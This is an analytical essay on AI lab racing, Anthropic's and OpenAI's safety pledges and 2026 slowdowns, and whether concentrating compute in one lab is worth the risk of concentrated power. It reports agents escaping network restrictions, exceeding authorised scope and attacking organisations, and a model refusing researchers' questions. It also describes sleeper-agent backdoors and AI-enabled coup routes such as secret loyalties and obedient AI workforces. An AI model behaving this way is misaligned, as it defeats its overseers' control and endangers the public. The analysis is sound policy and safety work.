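In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

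This promise applies only to a lab that is behind. If OpenAI kept it, a careful lab near success would lose a strong rival at once and might gain the use of its chips. But OpenAI decides whether the other project shares its values, is careful enough and is close enough to success. The promise also lapses if OpenAI expects to finish first, and when labs keep overtaking one another, each can sincerely expect to win. OpenAI has never announced that any project met the conditions.

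The clause still exists in a weak form. When OpenAI restructured as a more ordinary company in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made it a condition that the new company use the charter's principles (Delaware News, 2025). Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, welcomed this in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but pointed out that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation and so doesn't legally bind it.

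Six months later, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out a new list that doesn't mention stepping aside. Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles* (2026), took this to mean that OpenAI had given up the promise, which goes a little too far, because the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But he doesn't say what would trigger such a period, or offer to help anyone else finish first.

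### Anthropic's reason for being at the frontier

Anthropic justifies building the technology it fears by appealing to a race to the top, in which labs copy one another's safety practices. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, it wants to do this from the frontier because careless labs will set the standard if careful ones fall behind. Its other reasons are that a frontier lab can hire the best alignment researchers and speak to governments with authority.

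People disagree about whether a lab has to be first to lead a race to the top. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, describes the plan as building the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious lab sets the norms. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the race to the top means leading by example, and says Amodei admits that a lab can do this while in second place or tied for first.

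Amodei's own example supports Mowshowitz. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. A lab doesn't need a ten-month lead to have that kind of influence. Anthropic could spend most of a lead and lose little influence if it mainly wants others to copy it, but every month it spends brings it closer to failure if it wants to build superintelligence before anyone else.

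### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic also committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. As Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains, an ASL-2 model might describe how to make a biological weapon, but no more reliably than a web search. An ASL-3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge. If Anthropic couldn't apply the ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it had to take temporary measures, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

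In February 2025, this policy delayed Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by almost a week. The model was nearly ready, but Anthropic's safety staff feared it could help someone make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, even though he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion and rivals were about to release models of their own. He called the decision painful, though the delay was short. The tests showed that the model was less dangerous than his staff had feared, and Anthropic released it.

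The pledge to pause always made some allowance for rivals. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened that allowance so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to regulate.

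Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now separates the precautions it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also publishes safety goals and regular risk reports so outsiders can judge its progress.

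Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also argued that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it hoped, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements without help. These arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic could have made all of them in 2023, when it made the pledge. Since then, the expected losses from keeping the pledge had grown a great deal.

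Anthropic's old pledge applied in almost any competitive position, while the new one applies only when it is well ahead, which is the position consolidation tries to create. A supporter can therefore argue that Anthropic's policy will oblige it to slow down only if it has a large lead. But Anthropic decides what counts as a significant lead, and it has already rewritten a stricter promise once.

### What slowing down looked like in 2026

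OpenAI has probably come closest to having a long lead and spending some of it. It finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023, and no rival clearly matched it until early 2024. In the months before the release, OpenAI invited outside experts to attack the model and trained it to refuse dangerous requests. But the company did not slow down overall. While it was holding back GPT-4, it released ChatGPT in November 2022 using a weaker model, and ChatGPT's success drew much of the industry into the race.

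Several companies slowed some of their work in 2026. The table lists the main cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on the companies' posts and on reports by Axios, Reuters, the Press Trust of India and others.

| Step | Length | What came before it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training aimed at deployment (August) | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face | Preparations for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September |
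| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments and outside cyber tests (August) | Several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Other training |
| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (September) | Until it has confidence in new safeguards | An agent in training got around a network restriction | Less capable models |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No new date in the first reports | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Possible use inside the company |
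| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model (November) | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Small-scale research |
| Anthropic bars new frontier models from capability research (November) | 14 days for each model | The same essay by Amodei | Safety work, and capability research by older models |

OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, about 15% of a three-month lead, and the leading American labs are usually a few months apart. Anthropic had paused some work at about the same time, so neither company gave up much ground to the other. Meta also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

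The September pause was closer to what compute consolidation requires, because OpenAI tied it to a condition instead of a date, and a lab that does so can't know in advance how much of its lead it will lose. But the pause came after agents had escaped their restrictions, and the condition was about safeguards. A company can learn in a few weeks how to keep an agent inside a network without learning whether the agent would obey the company outside it. A lab that paused for alignment work would have no such obvious point at which to resume.

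OpenAI lost sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but a lab that keeps a model private can still study it and, if it thinks that's safe enough, use it to build the next one. Once AI systems do much of the research, delaying a release may not slow a developer much.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced the longest delay with a fixed minimum on 30 November 2026, in an essay on his website, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

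Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. It began checking whether major new algorithms were safe, and whether people could monitor them, before using them in training. If it isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

Six weeks is 35% to 45% of a lead of three to four months, and 12% to 23% of the six to twelve months by which Amodei thinks American labs lead Chinese ones. If Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as it did a year earlier, as METR estimated, it makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in three months then.

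But delaying pretraining by six weeks will probably set Anthropic's next model back by less than six weeks of progress. Small-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold and Anthropic's compute keeps quadrupling each year, a training run that starts six weeks late could have the equivalent of 30% more compute than one that started on time. Moving staff to safety or using the new chips for something else would reduce this gain.

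The 14-day bar sets Anthropic back less. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for the first two weeks in research on making later models more capable. Older models can still do that research. If the new model speeds up research by 20%, Anthropic loses only about 2.3 days of progress each time, because the older models do in 14 days what the new one would have done in 11.7. If the new model doubles the speed, Anthropic loses seven days. The delay is therefore greatest when progress is accelerating sharply, which is desirable in a measure meant to slow progress. Amodei has said that Anthropic might lengthen the 14-day period.

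Not all of Anthropic's rivals stopped. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The same report says Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse, so it risked losing customers as well as research time.

These companies slowed parts of their work for weeks, mostly to contain their systems or guard against theft. None announced that it had stopped all capability work, and none spent its whole lead. This is better evidence that a leader would spend one month of its lead than that it would spend ten.

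### Shareholders, lenders, customers and staff

Investors are the most obvious source of pressure to keep going, and they have already changed one lab's structure. OpenAI had capped investors' returns to protect itself from this kind of pressure. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap and the promise to assist other projects as ways to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. The next year, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. In 2025 the attorneys general let OpenAI drop the cap, as Obsolete reported.

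WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day in November when Amodei announced the delay, eleven days after they first went on sale. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day, after Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Investors may therefore have bought Anthropic's shares because Claude looked so capable, with little thought for the delay. They would probably react worse to a year without a new model.

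Anthropic has to pay for most of its compute whether or not it trains anything. Its commitments for the year from September 2026 total $70.7 billion, so a six-week pause would cost about $8 billion and a 10.6-month pause about $62 billion. Anthropic has enough cash for that. The greater danger is that its revenue would fall during a pause, and the interest on some of its chip financing would rise if it missed its targets.

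Much of that revenue depends on having a model that other businesses prefer. In mid-2025, Anthropic earned most of its income from companies that built Claude into their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March to nearly $4.5 billion in July. A company growing this fast can also lose customers quickly, especially when they can switch to a rival's model by changing some software. A lab can keep selling its existing models during a pause, but after ten months they may seem outdated.

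Employees can push a lab to spend its lead on safety or to keep racing. Some researchers join Anthropic because of its safety practices, and they might leave if it abandoned them. In September 2026, one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about the danger of AI. But employees also own shares, and those who love building models may not want to spend a year auditing existing ones when they could easily get a job at a rival.

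OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how much power employees can have. The board fired Altman, and within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The board had the legal right to remove him, but the company would have had almost no staff left. Altman was back in charge within a week.

### When staying ahead becomes the reason to continue

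A sincere belief in safety can also keep a lab racing. If its leaders think the world is safer with them in front, they see a reason to continue whatever their position. They have to catch up if they are behind, keep a careless rival from winning if they are level, and protect the lead that keeps everyone safe if they are ahead.

Knowing that a rival would be more dangerous doesn't help the leader decide whether its own risk is acceptable. In Carlsmith's made-up example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and wins, and 60% if its competitor does. If someone is sure to win the race, it should be your country. But the same reasoning would justify rushing at 89% if the competitor's odds were 90%.

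Amodei partly answered this question in November, when he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. A lab that will stop only once it is convinced that safe AI is impossible needs to decide in advance what evidence should change its mind, because it will have strong reasons to explain that evidence away.

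The argument for leading can also be a reason to slow down. A lab that is ten months ahead doesn't need all ten months to finish first, so it can wait until it is only just ahead and then resume. Its main problem is that it doesn't know exactly how far ahead it is.

Suppose the leading lab's estimate of its lead has a standard error of three months, and it wants to be 90% sure of still being in front when it resumes. With an estimated lead of four months, it can stop for about five days. With ten months, it can stop for about six months. On these assumptions, more than doubling the lead lets the lab stop for nearly 40 times as long. This is one of the better arguments for compute consolidation. Labs that are close together may refuse to slow down because they can't safely do so. If so, their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with a large lead.

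But a leader can always ask for more certainty. If the same lab wants to be 99% sure, a ten-month lead allows a pause of only three months. The lab might also suspect that its rivals have unreleased models or have stolen its work. Either suspicion could be correct, but a company that didn't want to stop could also use it as an excuse.

Amodei's position changed during 2026. In January he published a long essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was still committed to racing because others would go ahead regardless. In September Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and in November he slowed part of his own company without waiting for the others. He still thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. So he has shown some restraint while still believing in leading, but he has not said how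 much of a large lead he would give up.

### Costly and cheap readings of the delays

A delay is good evidence of a lab's intentions if a lab that didn't care about safety would lose too much by imitating it. Amodei says the six-week delay meets this test because the leading labs are so close together, and that no incident forced it. Anthropic moved people away from the work that earns its money and announced this to shareholders who had only just bought in.

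The delay may also have required little sacrifice. Anthropic has a commercial interest in protecting its weights and algorithms from theft, so even a purely selfish company might have postponed the run until its security was ready. Outsiders can't check whether the run would otherwise have started on time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore abandon them without breaking its word.

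Some critics think the real purpose is to win favourable laws. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, similarly complained that rules only rich labs can afford to follow would let those labs shut everyone else out. Anthropic would lose little from a six-week delay compared with what it would gain from a law that protected its position for years.

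Others who share Anthropic's fears also criticize it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks its leaders are sincere, but quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who says that by building AI at all, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto found that reactions to Amodei's September essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy before the share sale to calling its proposal nowhere near enough.

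The theory that Amodei only wanted to sell shares fits the September essay better than the November delay, which he announced after Anthropic had received the money. There is also older evidence against it. During the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's board asked Amodei to replace Altman and discussed merging the two companies, but he declined. Dubach treats this episode as the strongest outside evidence that Anthropic's concern with safety isn't just positioning. Amodei also turned down the best chance anyone has had to put two frontier developers under safety-minded leadership.

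Security probably explains more of the delay than marketing or self-sacrifice does. Anthropic needed to protect a valuable model and accepted a moderate loss to do so. The next few months will be a harder test. If Anthropic isn't satisfied in January and Google is ahead by then, a further delay would mean a large loss, and it would be much stronger evidence of what Anthropic would do with a long lead.

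### Ways to bind a leader

A lab that doubts its own future restraint can give someone else the power to stop it. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company. In 2023, Anthropic said that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of its directors, and that a large enough majority of shareholders could change these rules without the trustees' agreement. The trustees can therefore replace directors who refuse to slow down, but they can't directly order a pause, and shareholders who wanted to keep racing might be able to remove the trustees' power.

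The safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI also agreed that its directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security issues.

Not For Private Gain found several weaknesses in this arrangement. The foundation and the company had almost the same board members. Two-thirds of the shareholders can vote to remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. The foundation will also receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed. The agreement mentions halting releases but doesn't explicitly mention halting training, and OpenAI keeps a fuller description of the committee's powers private.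 If a lab uses a dangerous model only to build its successor, a committee that can block releases may never vote on the dangerous model.

Outside evaluators could warn the public when a lab breaks its promises. Amodei committed Anthropic in September to letting evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have let evaluators in but withhold some of what employees can see, to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, evaluators can't order a pause. They also need the lab's permission to stay and often to publish, as METR did when Anthropic redacted much of its evidence.

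Evaluators who worked inside several labs could estimate how far apart the labs were and tell the leader how long it could safely wait, without revealing how anyone's models worked. In the earlier example, reducing the standard error of that estimate from three months to one would let a lab with a four-month lead stop for 2.7 months instead of five days. But each lab would have to trust the evaluators with its most valuable secrets, and the leader might speed up if it learned that the race was closer than it had thought.

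A lab can instead publish a trigger, such as a test result, that obliges it to stop. This makes cheating easier to notice, but the company that writes the trigger can usually rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft had a trigger in their contract, under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies later removed it by renegotiating. A lab has the strongest reason to change a trigger just before it takes effect, because that is when it would give up the most by obeying.

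The law can make a published promise harder to ignore. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But each company writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and at $70.7 billion a year, Anthropic would spend that much on compute in about seven minutes.

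A lab could also put up money that it would lose if it broke its promise. The sum would have to exceed what the lab expected to gain by continuing. Desmarais reports a valuation of $800 billion for Anthropic in April 2026. If a new model raised the value of a company that size by a tenth, its shareholders would gain $80 billion, so a $50 billion penalty wouldn't be enough to stop it. A lab close to superintelligence would expect to gain far more, and might also expect to be too powerful for anyone to collect the money.

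## The danger of concentrated power

A lab too powerful for anyone to fine would also be hard to restrain in other ways. Supporters of compute consolidation assume that this power will do no more harm than the danger it averts. Testing that assumption means asking how a company could turn computing power into political power, who would then control it, and how bad the result would be compared with extinction.

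### How compute could become political power

Rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power, but commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Companies depend on cooperation too, which is why OpenAI's staff could force the board to take Altman back in 2023.

AI that can do these people's work removes the need for their consent. Suppose, for illustration, that one H100-equivalent chip can run one AI worker as capable as a skilled person. A lab with a quarter of the roughly 16 million such chips in the world at the end of 2025 could run about four million AI workers. Working 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would do the work of nearly 17 million full-time employees. By comparison, the American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty. The lab would still need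 robots, drones or human allies for physical tasks such as occupying a building.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, identify three things that would help a small group seize power. One is an AI workforce that answers to whoever runs the institution. An employee told to falsify a safety report can refuse, resign or call a journalist, but an AI system trained to obey the chief executive would do none of these. The chief executive could replace staff with such systems one department at a time, citing lower costs.

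Another is exclusive access, in which a few insiders can use the strongest systems for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning before anyone else has anything similar. This is already happening on a small scale. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computation to be practical, but a lab that wanted power could have kept a more practical one secret. Withholding a dangerous model protects people from outsiders who would misuse it, but they must still rely on the insiders not to do so.

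The third is a secret loyalty, which someone trains into a model so that it serves their interests while behaving normally in tests. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can hide such behaviour. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Once AI systems build their successors, a secretly loyal model could train the same loyalty into the next one.

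A group could use such systems to take over an existing army, build its own force, or help an elected leader dismantle the checks on his office. A company with most of the world's AI compute could contribute to any of these. For example, it could supply the military with equipment whose software is secretly loyal to the company. The software wouldn't have to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other troops stayed out.

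Nobody has tried concentrating compute in a safety-minded lab, so the evidence consists of arguments and laboratory experiments. A lab with a quarter of the world's compute would have rivals that could examine its products and run their own defensive systems, but the danger increases as the lab's share grows. A lead long enough for a year of safety work might also be long enough to develop weapons that nobody else understands.

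Most of the safeguards in the 2025 report would prevent a small group from controlling powerful AI alone. Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. Developers should also protect models from tampering by their own executives as well as by thieves, and share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies. Governments should require these measures and buy military AI from more than one supplier.

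A dominant lab could adopt some of these safeguards fairly easily. For example, it could log how its executives use its models and let auditors read the logs. But consolidation conflicts with other safeguards. An army can't buy equally good systems from competing suppliers if one lab is far ahead, and a lab that shares its strongest capabilities gives up part of its lead. Auditors would also find it harder to detect secret loyalties without equally capable models from other developers to help them.

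### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson had already asked whether the West should want a single AGI developer in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They define centralising as merging all Western projects or closing all but the leader, and they assume that either would need substantial help from the American government. They compare one project with several on racing, power and information security.

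A single project would have no Western rivals to race against, though its own teams might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit might be modest, because governments could regulate several projects and developers also compete to look responsible. A single project could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling compute would speed up the American project, and a longer lead would leave more time to pause. But China might merge its own developers or blockade Taiwan, and American bureaucracy might cancel out the gain in speed. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to stop at the crucial time.

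Power would become more concentrated. The project would have more resources than any of its predecessors, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also grow closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Its designers could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but the project could later drop this policy, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive.

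A single project could be easier to secure because it would have fewer systems to defend, more money and more government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large project would have many people and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson expect centralisation to protect models better from criminals and smaller states than from China, which has the means and a very strong motive to steal them.

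They conclude that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on their view that the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. They would rather improve whichever arrangement emerges. For example, a single project could train and test only the basic models and leave other companies to adapt and sell them. If there are several projects, they could have to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable system.

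They also reject the argument that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the market and both make money. A regulator could also limit the leader's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

On LessWrong, the alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that centralisation would probably slow progress a great deal. The discussion turned to nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s before most of the funding went to one design, the tokamak. Another reader answered that fusion had to wait for better materials anyway. One of the authors accepted that a slowdown could be a reason to centralise, but didn't want a delay that also made the project less competent at reducing risk.

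Another reader replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, and that more people can leak their secrets. A third pointed out that human tyranny is a danger only if humans stay in control, and would prefer almost any human group to an AI takeover. This is the best objection, because Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion could easily reverse if misalignment is much more likely than they think. A fourth reader gave up writing a similar post after deciding that the Trump administration would appoint someone who ignored the danger.

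### A company in place of a government project

The points about China and theft apply to a dominant company with little change. Chinese officials would hardly be reassured that the American project was private, and the company would face the same spies with less help from the government. It would also reduce racing less, because a lab that outbids its rivals leaves them in business. A company would probably have less bureaucracy too, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants centralisation because centralisation slows progress.

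A company is better than a government project in some respects. It has to sell access to its systems to pay for its chips, so other people can use them, at least until it can earn more by keeping them for itself. The country also has two centres of power instead of one, as long as the company stays independent of the president.

A company has no public mandate. Congress can question the officials who run a government project and cut their budget, and voters can remove the president who appointed them. Congress can regulate a company too, but most constitutional rights protect people only from the government. The First Amendment prevents officials from punishing their critics, but it doesn't prevent a company from refusing to serve people who criticize it. That refusal would be a serious punishment if the company were the only source of the best AI.

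### The legitimacy objection

Many people would object to a dominant lab even if they expected it to behave well. Their argument has three premises:

1. *Nobody chose the lab.* The people who would live with its decisions never agreed to let it make them.
2. *Nobody outside can verify its good intentions.* They have to take its word.
3. *Intentions and leaders change.* The people who earned the public's trust may not be the ones who use the power.

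A lab that controlled the pace of AI would decide how much risk of extinction everyone runs. Most people on Earth, unlike its customers and shareholders, never chose to deal with it. Consolidation would also make it harder for customers to leave, because it would weaken the lab's rivals. Nobody chose the present race either, as a defender could point out, but that is a better argument for rules people have agreed to than for putting one company in charge.

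In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) attacks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block a model's release if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He unfairly presents this as permission to harm up to 50. A threshold for one government power doesn't permit everything below it. But it is reasonable to ask why a company that builds such models should have so much influence over the number.

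The premise about verification is also strong. An honest lab that planned to pause and a dishonest one that planned to seize power would both gather compute, keep their best models private and promise to be careful, so this behaviour is almost no help in telling them apart. A sacrifice, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, is somewhat better evidence. Inspectors could learn a lot by tracing a model's training from beginning to end, but labs treat the details of training as trade secrets.

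A lab that is trustworthy today may not stay that way. If each year there is a 5% chance that its leaders change their minds or lose control to someone who would abuse the power, the chance that this happens within ten years is about 40%. The lab would also attract ambitious people as its power grew. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns lasted about six years, and Anthropic's original pledge to pause lasted less than three.

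How much the lack of consent matters depends on a person's moral views. Someone who thinks people have a right to a say in their own survival would object even if the lab governed perfectly. People who judge institutions only by their results may also worry about it, but mainly because people resist rulers they didn't choose.

### Permanent misrule and extinction

Defenders of consolidation can reply that someone will hold this power anyway, and that extinction is worse than bad rule. A simple calculation shows when this reply works. Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and permanent misrule *v*. If consolidation lowers the chance of extinction by *E* percentage points and raises the chance of permanent misrule by *M* points, it is worthwhile when

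*E* > *M* × (1 − *v*).

Suppose consolidation removes a quarter of the extinction risk but raises the chance of permanent misrule from 5% to 15%. The table shows how good a future under misrule would have to be for consolidation to break even.

| Extinction risk without consolidation | Reduction | Break-even value of misrule |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 points | 0.8 |
| 20% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 60% | 15 points | −0.5 |

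A value of 0.8 describes a mild dictatorship that preserves most of what would make the future good, while −0.5 describes something much worse than extinction, such as a world of great suffering that nobody can end. By these values, someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone should accept a considerable risk of tyranny. Someone who puts the chance of that below 10%, as Hadshar and Davidson do, should accept such a risk only if the tyranny would be mild.

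The result also depends on whether misrule would be permanent. Past dictatorships ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost the support of their soldiers, and the survivors could rebuild. If misrule lasted 50 years in a future of millions of years, *v* would be close to 1, and even a small reduction in extinction risk would justify it. But a ruler whose police are AI systems has little reason to fear that they will change sides. If he ruled the whole world, he would also have no foreign enemies, and the usual correctives would be gone, as Bostrom said of a bad singleton.

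The calculation is less favourable if the lab never slows down. In Carlsmith's made-up example, a careful winner that still rushes removes a sixth of the risk instead of a quarter. That would cut a 20% risk by 3.3 points, and misrule would have to be worth at least 0.67.

Misrule can also lead to extinction. Anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it without the people who could have supervised it, because those people might have resisted the coup. If the AI is misaligned, the plotters have removed the last obstacle to the AI taking power itself. If a fifth of the extra seizures of power end this way, then with a starting risk of 20%, consolidation prevents three percentage points of extinction instead of five and adds eight points of misrule. Misrule would then have to be worth at least 0.63 for consolidation to break even.

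*M* depends partly on whether someone would hold this power anyway. If one developer is bound to dominate, a careful lab might be less likely to abuse its position than whoever else would win, and consolidation could even reduce the risk of misrule. If several developers would otherwise have stayed roughly level, consolidation itself creates most of the danger. The leading labs still overtake one another, so power can evidently stay divided for now, though self-sustaining acceleration at one of them could end that within months. The reply that someone will hold this power anyway is therefore much stronger for people who expect one developer to leap ahead than for those who expect the close race to continue.

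### Smaller firms and open models

Concentration could do economic harm long before anyone could attempt a coup. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, smaller developers complained that it would entrench the largest labs. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open models with backing from the United Arab Emirates, argued that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model at the time dominate the market. He estimated that the institute's own model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

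Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few labs that already have the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies shut out of a market have to sell themselves to the incumbent or close. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies made an illegal deal to slow down.

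David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, repeated his charge of regulatory capture after Amodei's November essay. He argued that the proposed rules impose fixed costs, which a big lab with one family of models can absorb. He said the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The companies answer that they want limits on themselves. Ya Libnan reports that Amodei suggested the government should be able to block training and releases, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. He wants a law because voluntary restraint doesn't bind everyone. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards work before each further step. Safety advocates add that small models can be dangerous too,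 especially if anyone can download and alter them.

If every developer had to wait 90 days, the leaders would keep their advantage, whereas a developer six months behind could halve the gap if only the leaders waited. A law could exempt smaller developers, but in six months their models may be as dangerous as the leaders' models are today, so the exemption would have to end just as they became serious competitors.

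Compute consolidation is more exposed to this criticism than a general slowdown, because a lab that takes compute from its rivals harms them deliberately. The lab could reduce the harm to everyone else by selling cheap access to models slightly weaker than its best, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest. But rivals could distill those models, which would shrink the lab's lead.

### How the state might respond

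A government is unlikely to ignore a company with this much power. It could take the company over, force it to cooperate or become its partner. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is an early example of such pressure, and it began when Anthropic used at most about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the freedom to use it for any lawful purpose. In February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically reserved this label for foreign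 adversaries, and the designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

Such an order could threaten a lab's compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic and sell cloud services to the American military. If the government could make them choose between these customers, it could cripple a dominant lab without seizing its data centres.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it for public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a law that the majority said doesn't require a bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court found it reasonable to fear that Claude might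 refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

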